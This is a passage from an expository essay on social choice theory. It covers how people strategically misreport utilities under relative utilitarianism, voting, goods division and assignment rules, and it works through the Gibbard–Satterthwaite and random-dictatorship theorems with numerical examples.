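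Renault and Trannoy show that the equilibrium outcome is unique and is always a median. With n people of equal weight, it is the median of their n ideals and the n − 1 evenly spaced numbers 1/n, 2/n and so on. For the council, the extra numbers are 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, and the median of all nine numbers is 40. The median of the ideals alone is 30, so exaggeration moves the outcome halfway from the mean to that median. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that taking the median of people's reported ideals and fixed extra numbers is strategyproof for preferences of this kind. The council could therefore get the same 40 percent from honest reports by using Moulin's rule with these four extra numbers.

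When everyone exaggerates, the outcome depends only on which side of it each person's ideal lies, not on how far away the ideal is. If the member who wanted 100 percent wanted 60 instead, the average of honest reports would fall to 42, but that member would still report 100 and the outcome would stay at 40.

In a large population where weight is unrelated to opinion, the outcome y is the point at which the share of people with ideals above y equals y itself. This limits how far the outcome can get from the honest mean, which Renault and Trannoy call μ. At least a share y of the people have ideals of y or more, so the mean must be at least y × y. The same reasoning from the other end gives a lower limit, and together they imply

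1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ y ≤ √μ.

If the mean is 0.5, averaging exaggerated reports gives an outcome between about 0.29 and 0.71. A majority vote chooses the median, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1 for the same mean. Averaging allows a narrower range of outcomes than majority voting whenever the mean is between 1/4 and 3/4.

The outcome doesn't always fall between the mean and the median. In one of Renault and Trannoy's cases, 60 percent of people have ideals spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, and the other 40 percent have an ideal of 0.4. The mean is 0.28 and the median is about 0.33, but the first group reports 0, the second reports 1, and the outcome is 0.4. This happens because people who want 0.4 can overstate their ideal by 0.6, while the others can understate theirs by at most 0.4.

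### How much the town loses

In the town's equilibrium under range normalization, A wins and provides 54.1 points of normalized utility per hundred people, while B would have provided 63. People like Ann give B a 0 even though they like it quite well, and they would cast the same ballots if they thought B was barely better than C.

That result depends on everyone holding the same belief about which race is close. Ann gives B a 1 if 0.3 p_AB is less than 0.7 p_BC. Let q be p_AB / (p_AB + p_BC), the chance that a near-tie involving B is with A. Ann then gives B a 1 if q is less than 0.7, which is her utility for B. Suppose people like Ann disagree about the race so widely that every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally common among them. Then 70 percent would give B a 1 and the rest a 0, so as a group they would give B as many points as if they had all been honest. The same holds for anyone with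 three options, so if beliefs are spread this evenly within each group, B wins the town after all. The totals can therefore reflect how strongly people feel even when individual ballots don't, provided people are unsure about the race in different ways.

The philosopher Aki Lehtinen has used simulations to argue that strategic voting often helps for much this reason. In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, Lehtinen (2008) simulates 2,000 elections for each combination of assumptions, each with 2,001 voters and three candidates. The program draws each voter's utilities at random between 0 and 1. Under approval voting, honest voters approve every candidate they value above their own average. Strategic voters receive a noisy signal of how everyone would vote honestly, use it to estimate the chances of near-ties, and approve each candidate for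 whom the expected gain from approval is positive. The noise ranges from 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points of vote share. Lehtinen then measures utilitarian efficiency, the percentage of elections won by the candidate with the highest total utility.

In some runs, voters who rank one candidate second tend to like that candidate a lot, while voters who rank another candidate second tend not to like that one much. All three candidates are still equally likely to be the most popular first choice. Honest plurality voting does badly in these runs because it records only first choices. *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting* (Lehtinen 2010) reports that when the pattern is strong, honest plurality voting elects the candidate with the highest total utility only about a third of the time. Strategic plurality voting does considerably better, and approval voting has high utilitarian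 efficiency whether voters are honest or strategic.

Lehtinen explains this by arguing that strategic votes partly offset one another. In one set of approval-voting runs, voters who ranked the well-liked candidate second had an average utility of 0.75 for that candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 87 percent of them approved the candidate. Among those who ranked the little-liked candidate second, the average utility was 0.25 and about 12 percent approved. Among those who ranked the third candidate second, the average was 0.5 and 50 percent approved. Approval rates rose with average utility, but the differences between them were larger.

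*The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) found similar gains under the Borda count, using 201 voters and again 2,000 elections per setup. Strategic voting raised utilitarian efficiency in nearly all of the main setups. The exceptions came when voters manipulated for any expected gain, which about 60 percent then did, and when their utilities for second choices differed little from one candidate to another. When voters required a moderate gain, only 10 to 12 percent voted strategically. *The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary Agendas* (Lehtinen, 2007) also reports higher average utility when voters act strategically on legislative agendas, under a broad range of assumptions.

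These gains depend on several conditions, one of which is that voters are not too confident in their signals. When Lehtinen made them extremely confident, all the near-tie chances came out as zero in about 42 percent of elections. Voters then approved only their favorite, and approval voting did about as poorly as honest plurality. Better information could also lower utilitarian efficiency. When the signals reflected how strongly voters liked the candidates, nearly everyone could see that the little-liked candidate would lose, so that candidate's supporters approved their second choices almost regardless of how much they liked them. Efficiency recovered when voters supported a second choice only if they valued it at 0.2 or more on a 0-to-1 scale.

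The 2008 study stretched some groups' utilities and shrank others' to check whether the results depended on one way of comparing people. Strategic behavior remained relatively beneficial, but strategic voting typically made a Condorcet winner less likely to be elected. Lehtinen accepts this drawback, arguing that preference intensities should count. Someone who thinks the Condorcet winner should win would see these results as evidence against strategic voting.

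Unlike voters in the equilibrium models, those in Lehtinen's simulations respond to a noisy poll of honest votes and don't account for others being strategic too. If they kept revising their beliefs, as the town did after its poll, they might come to agree on which race is close, and their votes would then reflect less of the intensity of their preferences.

These results also do not show that exaggeration improves relative utilitarianism. Plurality and Borda ballots don't record how strongly people feel, so strategic votes can add information that honest ones leave out. Range-normalized reports record strength of feeling directly. If everyone reports honestly, the option with the highest total normalized utility already wins, so by that standard exaggeration can only match the honest result or worsen it. (Lehtinen adds up utilities whose ranges vary from person to person, and by that standard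 honest range-normalized reports can also fail to choose the best option.) Approval voting's good performance in the simulations, even with strategic voters, is more relevant to relative utilitarianism because range voting becomes equivalent to approval voting in a large election. The loss from exaggeration may therefore often be small.

The loss in utilitarian efficiency can be large if only some people exaggerate. In the 2010 study, Lehtinen ran 1,000 elections per setup in which particular groups voted strategically and everyone else voted honestly. Under plurality voting, when strategic voting lowered utilitarian efficiency, the strategic group usually hurt itself and would have had reason to stop. Under approval voting, the strategic group usually gained. In one setup, only the third candidate's supporters were strategic. They withheld most of the second approvals they would honestly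 have given to the candidate with the highest total utility. Other voters still approved their second choices, including the third candidate, who often won as a result.

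## What happens when goods are divided by reported utilities

Relative utilitarianism can be used to divide goods as well as to choose an election winner. Everyone has to live with the same winner, but each person may care only about their own share of the goods. In theory, lying about utilities can then lead to the division that a market would have produced.

Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, models a game in which several people share a stock of divisible goods. Each person reports a utility function over bundles, which are amounts of each good. The function must be increasing, so that more is never worse, and concave, so that the average of two bundles is at least as good as a coin toss between them. Range normalization sets the utility of getting nothing to 0 and of getting everything to 1, and the rule picks the division with the highest total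 normalized utility.

Suppose Dora and Emil are dividing 12 crates of apples and 12 jars of honey. Dora's true utility is 0.6 for all the apples and 0.4 for all the honey, while Emil's is 0.9 and 0.1. Each crate or jar adds as much as the one before for both. If they report honestly, a crate adds 0.075 to Emil's utility and 0.05 to Dora's, so he gets all the apples and she gets all the honey. He ends up with 0.9 and she has 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 she would get from half of everything.

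Dora could do far better by claiming that she values the goods exactly as Emil does but can use only 99 percent of their total value. Each crate and jar would then add slightly more to her reported utility than to his until she reached that limit. Emil would keep goods he values at 0.01, and Dora's true utility would rise to at least 0.96.

### The market division

Suppose Dora and Emil each get the same amount of artificial money and every good has a price. Each buys their favorite bundle among those they can afford. If their purchases add up to exactly the available goods, the result is an equal-income competitive equilibrium. In the constrained version, nobody may ask for more of a good than exists.

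Suppose the whole stock costs 1, with all the apples costing 0.6 and all the honey 0.4, and each person has 0.5 to spend. Emil spends everything on apples and gets 10 crates. Dora gets the same utility per unit of money from either good, so she is willing to buy all the honey and the other 2 crates of apples. Her utility is 0.5 and Emil's is 0.75.

Sobel proves that every constrained equal-income competitive equilibrium for people's true utilities is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the reporting game. Sobel also gives conditions under which the game has no other outcomes in pure-strategy equilibria, where nobody chooses their report at random.

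To see how false reports can support the market division, suppose there are n people and each of them reports

min(1, n × the cost of the bundle at the market prices).

With these reports, everyone claims to care only about market value and to have no use for more than an equal share of it. The reports are flat beyond that share, so "increasing" has to allow flat stretches. The total reaches its maximum, n, whenever everyone's bundle costs 1/n. Many divisions meet this condition, including the market division, so the game needs a way to select the market division.

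Nobody can then get a more expensive bundle by changing their report. Suppose Dora changes hers and the rule gives her a bundle costing t, where t is more than 1/n. Shrinking the bundle in proportion until it costs 1/n lowers its reported value by at most 1 − 1/(nt), because her report is concave. If the others share everything else equally, each has goods costing 1/n, and their total reported utility rises by at least nt − 1. That is more than Dora loses, so the rule would not have given her the larger bundle. With two people and t = 0.6, for example, Dora loses at most 0.17 and Emil gains at least 0.2.

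Dora can therefore get only bundles she could have afforded in the market, whatever she reports. She already has the best of those, and everyone else already has the best bundle they could have afforded.

### The same outcome from other rules

Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, showed that market divisions are equilibrium outcomes for two people under a class of bargaining solutions that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Miyagawa (2002), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*, defines these two solutions and relative utilitarianism on a common scale, where each person's utility is 0 if the two fail to agree and 1 at that person's best outcome. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two utilities, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution maximizes the lower one.

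A simpler misreport is enough under the first two rules. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, supports the market division with reports that value each bundle at its market cost, with no upper limit. This works because those rules guarantee each person a minimum utility, as measured by their report. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, for example, tossing a coin for everything would give Dora and Emil 0.5 each. With concave reports, some division is at least as good as the coin toss for both, so the lower utility can't be less than 0.5.

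Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, proves the same guarantee for the Nash solution. Let (v, w) be the two people's utilities at the solution. The tangent to the curve of equal products at that point meets the axes at 2v and 2w. The set of possible utility pairs is convex, so it lies on or below this tangent. Since the set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), 2v and 2w are at least 1, so each person's utility is at least 1/2. If Emil reports market costs as his utilities, he is therefore sure to get goods costing at least half of the total, leaving Dora at most half.

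Maximizing a sum gives no such guarantee. Pivato (2007) observes in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* that relative utilitarianism will reduce one person's gain whenever this increases someone else's by more. This is how Emil lost nearly everything when he reported honestly. Claiming to need only an equal share protects him because it doubles the value of each unit he receives up to that share.

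When there is only one good, the Nash solution and relative utilitarianism encourage opposite misreports. Kıbrıs recounts earlier findings that under the Nash solution, people do best to report the least concave utility function available, which leads to an equal split. Under relative utilitarianism, they instead report sharply curved utility functions that reach 1 at half of the good, which leads to the same split.

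Kıbrıs extends the market result to any number of people who already own some of the goods, and to every efficient rule that leaves no one worse off than they started, judged by the utilities they report. Lahiri (1989), in *Coalitional Fairness and Distortion of Utilities*, finds market equilibria under another family of rules that choose divisions that are fair between groups as well as between individuals. The market division is therefore not a reason to prefer relative utilitarianism to these other rules.

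It has some attractive properties. Nobody prefers another person's bundle, because everyone could have afforded it, and nobody gets less utility than they would from an equal share of every good. Dora got less than that when both reported honestly. But market demand depends only on which bundles people prefer, not on how strongly they prefer them.

### From equilibrium to prediction

To choose reports that support a market division, people must already know its prices. They must also expect the same division, and there may be many. Dora and Emil have a range of constrained equilibria, because the apples can cost anything from 0.6 to 0.9. At prices above 0.6, Dora would like to spend all her money on honey, but she can't buy more than 12 jars and spends the rest on apples. She gets all the honey in every row of this table.

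| Division | Dora's crates | Emil's crates | Dora's utility | Emil's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 0 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Apples cost 0.60 | 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Apples cost 0.75 | 4 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Apples cost 0.90 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Dora and Emil disagree about which of these equilibria they want, and Sobel's result gives no reason to expect any particular one. The constraint on purchases has no effect if everyone prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle missing one of them. Even then, people have to break ties in the same way. In Kıbrıs's version, each person submits a proposed division along with their report, and the average of the proposals is chosen if it is among the tied divisions.

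The division also depends on the restriction to concave reports. Gómez drops this restriction for two people who bargain under the Nash solution and whose rankings of bundles are already known. If their reports do not produce a convex set of utility pairs, a coin toss decides who gets everything. In one example, both people rank bundles by the product of the amounts of two goods, but the first is more averse to risk. They split both goods equally when reports must be concave, but the first person can end up with any share of both goods from a quarter to a half when the restriction is dropped.

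A planner could instead ask for honest utilities and compute the market division directly. When utilities add up across goods, this is the same as using the Nash solution, as *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (2017) explains. If Dora gets a fraction s of the apples, the product of the true utilities is (0.6s + 0.4) × 0.9(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1/6, or 2 crates. However, *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) notes that people can manipulate this rule by misreporting their utilities for goods they receive. If Dora reports 0.8 for the apples and 0.2 for the honey, the price of the apples rises to 0.8, so Emil can afford only 7.5 crates and Dora gets the other 4.5.

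Nash equilibrium requires people to predict each other's reports, which is much harder when their preferences are private. If two people do know each other's preferences, an arbitrator who doesn't can still get the relative utilitarian outcome for their true utilities. Miyagawa does this with a four-stage game:

1. The first person proposes a guaranteed utility for each of them. The two numbers must add up to at least 1.
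2. The second person accepts these numbers or replaces them with another pair that has the same sum. Accepting gives the second person the next move; otherwise the first person moves.
3. The mover can propose an outcome or quit. Quitting gives the mover their favorite outcome with a probability equal to their guaranteed utility, and otherwise there is no agreement.
4. If the mover proposed an outcome, the other person accepts it or takes the same kind of gamble with their own guarantee.

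The second person will choose the pair that is best for them among those the two can achieve. The first person gets the rest of the sum, so they want the sum to be as high as possible. If they set the sum too high to achieve, the second person accepts and quits. The only equilibrium in which every move is optimal when it is made produces the division with the highest achievable sum. Miyagawa's proof assumes that the boundary of what the two can achieve is strictly curved, which rules out Dora and Emil's straight-line utilities. Miyagawa also shows that relative utilitarianism fails a condition that a rule must meet for some game's Nash equilibria to always match the rule's honest outcomes. Under the same assumption about what people know, the market division therefore results from asking for utility functions all at once, and a different procedure can avoid it.

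### Goods that cannot be split

Market prices may not exist for indivisible goods. If Dora and Emil have equal money and both want the only piano, then at any price either both can afford it or neither can.

In a simple alternative, each person divides 100 points among the goods, and each good goes to whoever assigned it the most points. This is relative utilitarianism with sum normalization instead of range normalization, applied to people whose utilities add up across goods. In *It's Not All Black and White*, Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025) examine how much someone must know about the others to manipulate this rule without risk. They call a false report profitable if it increases the person's utility for at least one combination of the others' reports, and safe if it never reduces that utility.

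A rule's degree of truthfulness is the smallest number of other people's reports that someone may need to know to find a false report that is both profitable and safe. If no amount of knowledge is enough, the rule is strategyproof and its degree is n, the number of people. Without normalization the degree is 0, because a person who claims the highest permitted value for every good never loses a good by doing so.

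Hartman and colleagues prove that the degree is exactly 1 when utilities are sum-normalized and there are at least three goods. Suppose Fay values a piano at 50, a desk at 30 and a lamp at 20, and everyone else reports 0, 20 and 80. If she reports truthfully, she gets the piano and the desk, which are worth 80 to her. If she instead reports 70, 10 and 20, she gets only the piano, worth 50.

The same trap works against any false report. Fay's points have a fixed total, so she must raise her number for at least one good and lower it for another. Suppose everyone else reports 0 for the good she raised, slightly more than her false number for the good she lowered, and more than her false number for all the rest. She then wins only the first good, when an honest report would have won her the second as well. This requires a third good because the others have to put their remaining points somewhere.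 With two goods and two people, exaggerating the good you prefer is safe, apart from ties, since it can only swap the worse good for the better one.

Suppose Fay learns that Gus will report 0 for the piano, 55 for the desk and 45 for the lamp. She wouldn't win the desk or the lamp with an honest report, so she loses nothing by putting all 100 points on the piano. If a third person, Hal, reports 60 for the piano, Fay wins it only because she lied.

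A degree of 1 means that knowing one report can be enough, but not that every report is. Gus's report had to rule out everything except the piano, and Fay would have learned much less from many other reports. But the degree measures protection only against people who refuse all risk. Someone willing to gamble, as Ann was in the three-person vote, may lie without knowing anyone's report for certain.

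Hartman and colleagues also construct a rule with degree n − 1, so a safe lie may require knowing everyone else's report. The rule ensures that nobody would envy another person's bundle if one item were removed from it. It uses the binary digits of the highest reported number to decide whom to favor. Lying could therefore move someone from the favored position to the unfavored one, depending on reports they haven't seen. The proof works only if the rule neither normalizes reports nor limits their size. With a limit, someone might be able to secure the favored position by reporting the maximum.

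### When everyone gets one object

In an assignment problem, there are as many objects as people and everyone gets exactly one. A rule may use lotteries, and people care only about their own object, unlike in an election, where random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity. Brandt (2026), in *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility*, cites a theorem that Lin Zhou proved in 1990. No assignment rule for three or more people can satisfy all of these conditions:

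- Efficiency: no other lottery over assignments would give someone higher expected utility without giving anyone else less.
- Strategyproofness.
- Equal treatment of equals: people who report the same utilities get the same expected utility.

Letting people choose in a fixed order is strategyproof and, if nobody is indifferent between objects, efficient. But two people with the same preferences get different results. Drawing the order at random restores equal treatment but loses efficiency.

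Suppose three housemates all rank the large room first, the medium room second and the small room last. Each has a utility of 1 for the large room and 0 for the small one. Ida and Jon value the medium room at 0.8, and Kim values it at 0.2. A random order gives each of them a one-third chance of each room, so Ida and Jon each have an expected utility of 0.6 and Kim has 0.4. If Kim instead had a 60 percent chance of the large room and a 40 percent chance of the small one, Ida and Jon could each have a 20 percent chance of the large room, 50 percent of the medium and 30 percent of the small. Kim's expected utility would rise to 0.6, and Ida's and Jon's would not change.

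This better lottery is another equal-income market equilibrium. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed that people use artificial money to buy chances of getting each object. If each housemate has 1 to spend, a guaranteed large room costs 5/3, a guaranteed medium room costs 4/3, and the small room is free. Such markets can always produce an efficient assignment in which nobody prefers another person's chances. But they are not strategyproof, because the rule must calculate the prices from people's reports.

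Collecting less information does not always prevent manipulation. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) considers the Nash solution when disagreement would give everyone an equal chance of each object. Even if every utility is either 0 or 1, some people can gain by misreporting which objects they want.

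## Why only random dictatorship is strategyproof

When housemates choose rooms in a random order, nobody gains by lying. In an election, the same procedure is a random dictatorship, because the first person's choice settles the outcome for everyone. In the town of people like Ann, Bob and Cal, letting one randomly drawn person decide gives A a 40 percent chance, B 35 percent and C 25 percent. The expected total is about 50 points of normalized utility per hundred people, less than the 54.1 that relative utilitarianism achieved even when everyone exaggerated.

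Since the 1970s, several theorems have shown how little else is available.

### Rules that leave nothing to chance

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved the first of these theorems. If a strategyproof rule always picks a single option and never uses chance, then either it has at most two possible outcomes or it has a dictator, someone who always gets their favorite among the possible outcomes.

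Gibbard proved the theorem for ballots of any kind, including score sheets, though people often state it only for ballots that rank the options. A ballot is a dominant strategy for Ann if no other ballot would serve her better, whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that in any procedure with no dictator and at least three possible outcomes, at least one voter will lack a dominant strategy for some preferences.

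Redesigning the ballot does not get around the theorem. Suppose some other ballot always gave everyone a dominant strategy. A clerk could then ask people for their preferences and fill in the best ballot for each of them. Nobody would have a reason to lie to the clerk, so the clerk and the ballot together would form a strategyproof rule, and the theorem would apply to that rule.

When there are at least three options and at least two people, relative utilitarianism with a fixed order for breaking ties lets any option win and has no dictator, so it is manipulable. If the rule breaks ties by lot instead, its outcomes are lotteries and the theorem does not apply.

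### Rules that return lotteries

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked what happens when a rule turns people's rankings into a lottery over the options. Two kinds of rule matter here:

- A unilateral rule lets only one person's report affect the lottery.
- A duple rule gives every option outside some fixed pair a probability of zero, whatever people report.

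A rule that gives Ann's first choice a 50 percent chance, her second 30 percent and her third 20 percent is unilateral. A majority vote between A and B that ignores C is duple. Both are strategyproof, and so is any rule that picks between such rules with fixed probabilities. For example, a council could put all the options' names in a hat, draw two and hold a majority vote between them. A member who lied could only help the option they like less.

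Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules. The main reason is that a rule based only on rankings must give no one a reason to lie, whatever utility function fits their ranking. Suppose Ann could raise the combined chance of her top two options from 60 to 70 percent by swapping them on her ballot. If she valued both at nearly 1 and everything else at nearly 0, she would gain by swapping them. By similar reasoning, when anyone swaps two neighboring options, probability can move only between those two. This restriction forces the rule to be a mixture of parts that each depend on one person's ballot or involve only one pair of options.

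These mixtures can fail to choose an option that everyone ranks first. If all the voters rank A first among three options, drawing two options from a hat leaves A out a third of the time. Gibbard therefore considered rules that never choose an option if everyone prefers another. With three or more options, a strategyproof rule that meets this condition must be a random dictatorship. It can't have a duple part, because everyone might prefer a third option to both members of the pair. Each unilateral part must choose its voter's favorite, because the other voters might share that voter's ranking.

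### What utilities might have added

The argument about Ann's top two options depends on the rule having no information about how much she likes them. If she reported utilities, the rule could treat a report of 1, 0.95 and 0 differently from a report of 1, 0.1 and 0. Changing her reported utility for one option could then affect the probabilities of all of them.

Some strategyproof rules do use this extra information. Suppose a rule uses Ann's reported utilities to select whichever is worth more to her, B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. She has no reason to lie, and the outcome depends on whether she values B at more than 0.5, which her ranking doesn't reveal. But the rule is unilateral, and it fails unanimity because A never gets more than a 50 percent chance.

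Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result about mixtures to any procedure in which each person has a finite list of possible ballots. Two years later, in an unpublished paper, Hylland allowed people to report any utilities and still found only random dictatorships. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, give a more transparent proof.

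They assume that there are at least three options and that everyone has a single favorite. Utilities are range-normalized. A random dictatorship gives each person i a fixed weight β_i, with all the weights adding up to 1. The chance of option x is then

the sum of β_i over everyone whose favorite is x.

The theorem is that a rule is strategyproof and satisfies unanimity if and only if it is a random dictatorship. Showing that a random dictatorship is strategyproof is easy. If the draw picks Ann, she gets whatever she named as her favorite, and if it picks someone else, her report has no effect.

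### The proof for two people

Suppose a strategyproof rule satisfies unanimity, Ann's favorite option is A, Bob's is B, and the only other option is C. Bob values A almost as much as B, with utilities of 1 for B, 1 − η for A and 0 for C, where η is a tiny positive number.

Bob could pretend that A is his favorite. Unanimity would then make A certain, which is worth 1 − η to him, so strategyproofness requires his honest report to be worth at least that much. If the honest report gives C probability c, it is worth at most 1 − c, so c can be at most η. As η shrinks to zero, A and B end up with all the probability.

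Let λ be A's share in that limit. It can't depend on how Ann scores B and C, because if one report with A on top gave A a larger share than another, she would always submit the one that gave A more. λ is also the same whether Ann or Bob is nearly indifferent between A and B, because both cases lead to the same limit as when both of them are.

The share might still depend on which options are the favorites. Suppose Ann's favorite got 60 percent when she reported A as her favorite and Bob reported B, but only 50 percent when she reported C and Bob reported B. Now give Ann utilities of 1 for C, 0.99 for A and 0 for B, and let Bob be nearly indifferent between B and C. If Ann is honest, she gets C half the time, for an expected utility of about 0.5. If she claims A is her favorite and B is close behind, she gets A 60 percent of the time, for an expected utility of about 0.59, so she would lie.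 Preventing this requires the two shares to be equal, and Dutta and colleagues link such comparisons to show that λ is the same for every pair of favorites.

This step needs a third option. With only two, a rule could choose A unless both people prefer B. Ann's share would then be 1 when she prefers A and Bob prefers B, and 0 when their preferences are reversed. That rule is strategyproof and satisfies unanimity, but it isn't a random dictatorship.

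It remains to show that C gets nothing even when neither person is nearly indifferent. Under a strategyproof rule, raising one option's reported utility never lowers its probability. To see why, let w and v be two utility functions that differ only in the utility of C, which is higher in v. Someone with utilities w can't gain by reporting v, and someone with utilities v can't gain by reporting w. Adding the two inequalities gives

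(v_C − w_C) × (C's probability under v − C's probability under w) ≥ 0.

Suppose C has some chance of winning. If we raise its utility in both reports until it almost ties with A for Ann and with B for Bob, C still has a positive probability. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three options in the limit.

Now replace Ann with someone whose utilities are 1 for C, almost 1 for A and 0 for B. Bob is still nearly indifferent between B and C, so by the earlier steps an honest report gives this person C with probability λ. Submitting Ann's report instead would give them either A or C with probability a + c. Since this can't be an improvement, λ ≥ a + c. The same argument for someone in Bob's place, with utilities of 1 for C, almost 1 for B and 0 for A, gives 1 − λ ≥ b + c. Adding these two inequalities gives

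1 ≥ a + b + 2c = 1 + c,

so c must be 0.

All the probability therefore goes to A and B. Ann can bring A's share as close to λ as she likes by claiming that B is almost as good, and Bob can likewise bring B's share as close to 1 − λ as he likes. Reporting honestly must get each of them at least as much, so A gets exactly λ and B gets exactly 1 − λ.

### From two people to many

The proof for larger groups adds one person at a time. Suppose the theorem holds for two people, and take a strategyproof rule that satisfies unanimity for Ann, Bob and Cal. If Ann and Bob must submit the same report, as if they were one person, the rule becomes a two-person rule that still satisfies unanimity. It is also strategyproof, because a change in the joint report is a change in Ann's report followed by a change in Bob's, and neither helps someone with their shared preferences. The two-person rule is therefore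 a random dictatorship in which the pair has some weight β and Cal has the rest.

If β is 0, neither Ann nor Bob has any influence, even when their reports differ. If β is positive, subtracting Cal's share from the lottery and dividing the remainder by β gives a rule for Ann and Bob. Dutta and colleagues show that this rule is strategyproof and satisfies unanimity, so it too is a random dictatorship.

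Cal's report cannot affect how Ann and Bob divide β. To see why, suppose Ann's favorite is also Cal's, and Bob's favorite is Cal's least-liked option. If Cal could shift weight from Bob to Ann by changing his report, he would. Each of the three people therefore has a constant weight. The same steps extend the result to four people, then five, and so on.

Hylland's original proof and a later one by Nandeibam instead assign each coalition the chance it can secure for an option that all its members like best, and show that these chances add up across separate coalitions. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) uses the merging argument to prove another random dictatorship theorem, for people who evaluate outcomes by conditional expected utility.

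### Everyone's second choice

A random dictatorship treats people equally if they all have the same weight. It never chooses an option that everyone likes less than some other option. But Dutta and colleagues use an extreme example to show what is wrong with random dictatorship.

Suppose 1,000 people must choose among 1,001 options. Each person has a different favorite, and the remaining option is everyone's second choice. A random dictatorship chooses that option with probability zero, whatever the weights.

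The example uses only rankings, but adding utilities shows how large the loss can be. Suppose everyone values the shared second choice at 0.99 and everything below it at 0. An equal-weight random dictatorship gives each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of their favorite, for an expected utility of 0.001. The second choice would give everyone 0.99, and relative utilitarianism would choose it because its total is 990, against 1 for each of the other options.

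Drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them is hardly better. The shared second choice would beat any other option by 999 votes to 1, but it has only about a 0.2 percent chance of being drawn.

### Utilities with a minimum gap

The two-person proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between their top two options. Dutta and colleagues examine what happens without such people by assuming that whenever someone prefers one option to another, the two utilities differ by at least some amount η. With three options, nobody can then value their middle option at more than 1 − η.

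Random dictatorship is no longer the only possibility. They construct this rule for Ann and Bob:

1. If they have the same favorite, choose it.
2. If they have different favorites and both value the third option at 0.5 or more, give that option a probability of 2d and each favorite 0.5 − d.
3. Otherwise, give each favorite a probability of 0.5.

When both people value the third option at 0.5 or more, each is willing to give up d of their favorite's chance, because the other person's favorite loses the same amount.

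The limit on d comes from one particular lie. Suppose Ann values C at 1, A at 1 − η and B at 0, while Bob likes B best, values C at 0.5 or more and likes A least. If Ann is honest, B and C each get 0.5, so she expects 0.5. She could claim that A is her favorite and C a good second choice. C would then become the compromise, and she would get A with probability 0.5 − d and C with probability 2d. This is no better for her than honesty only if

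(1 − η)(0.5 − d) + 2d ≤ 0.5, or d ≤ η / (2(1 + η)).

The compromise option can therefore get at most η/(1 + η). The table shows what this is worth when both people value the compromise as highly as the minimum gap allows.

| Minimum gap | Highest chance of the compromise | Expected utility for each person | Utility if the compromise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 9.1% | 0.536 | 0.90 |
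| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.505 | 0.99 |

An equal-weight random dictatorship would give each person 0.5. The improvement is small and shrinks as compromises become more attractive, because the people who would gain the most from a compromise would also lose the least by lying to get one.

This pattern is general. Dutta and colleagues consider any sequence of minimum gaps that shrinks to zero and, for each gap, a strategyproof rule that satisfies unanimity. Some random dictatorship matches the limit of these rules at every set of utilities where they converge. They didn't find the largest probability that a compromise can have at each gap, and they suspect that few such rules exist when there are four or more options.

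The minimum gap has to hold for people's real utilities. Printing only whole numbers from 0 to 10 on the ballot doesn't prevent someone from valuing two options at 1 and 0.99.

### Asking for efficiency as well

Unanimity is a weak requirement. Efficiency in expected utility is stronger and rules out a lottery if another lottery would be better for everyone. Gibbard's 1977 paper shows that this requirement also eliminates random dictatorships, except those that give one person all the weight.

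Suppose Ann and Bob each have a weight of 0.5 and different favorites, and both value C at 0.6. The random dictatorship gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so both would prefer getting C for certain. With unequal weights, suppose Ann has a weight of 0.9 and values C at 0.95, while Bob values it at 0.15. The random dictatorship gives them 0.9 and 0.1, so both would again prefer C. For any division of the weight, there are utilities for C just above what each person expects from the draw. Gibbard proved the random dictatorship result for rules based on rankings, and Brandt credits Hylland with the corresponding result for rules that use utilities.

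Hylland and Nandeibam also studied people with several favorites. They found that each person still has a fixed weight, which the rule must distribute among that person's favorites, but not every way of distributing it is strategyproof. For example, if the rule broke a tie between two of Ann's favorites by choosing the one Bob liked less, Bob could gain by reversing his reported ranking of the two.

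The usual solution is random serial dictatorship, which puts everyone in a random order. The first person narrows the options to their favorites, the second person narrows those further, and so on. This is strategyproof, but it can produce a lottery that everyone dislikes. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give an example with four people:

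| Person | First choice | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c, tied | b, d |
| 2 | b and d, tied | a, c |
| 3 | a | d, b, c |
| 4 | b | c, a, d |

Random serial dictatorship chooses a and b with probability 5/12 each, and c and d with probability 1/12 each. All four people would prefer a coin toss between a and b, whatever their exact utilities. For example, person 1 would still have a 50 percent chance of a first choice and would no longer risk getting d.

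No other rule solves this problem while treating all people alike (anonymity) and all options alike (neutrality). In *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016) prove that, with at least four people and four options, no anonymous and neutral rule is both efficient and strategyproof when people may have ties in their rankings.

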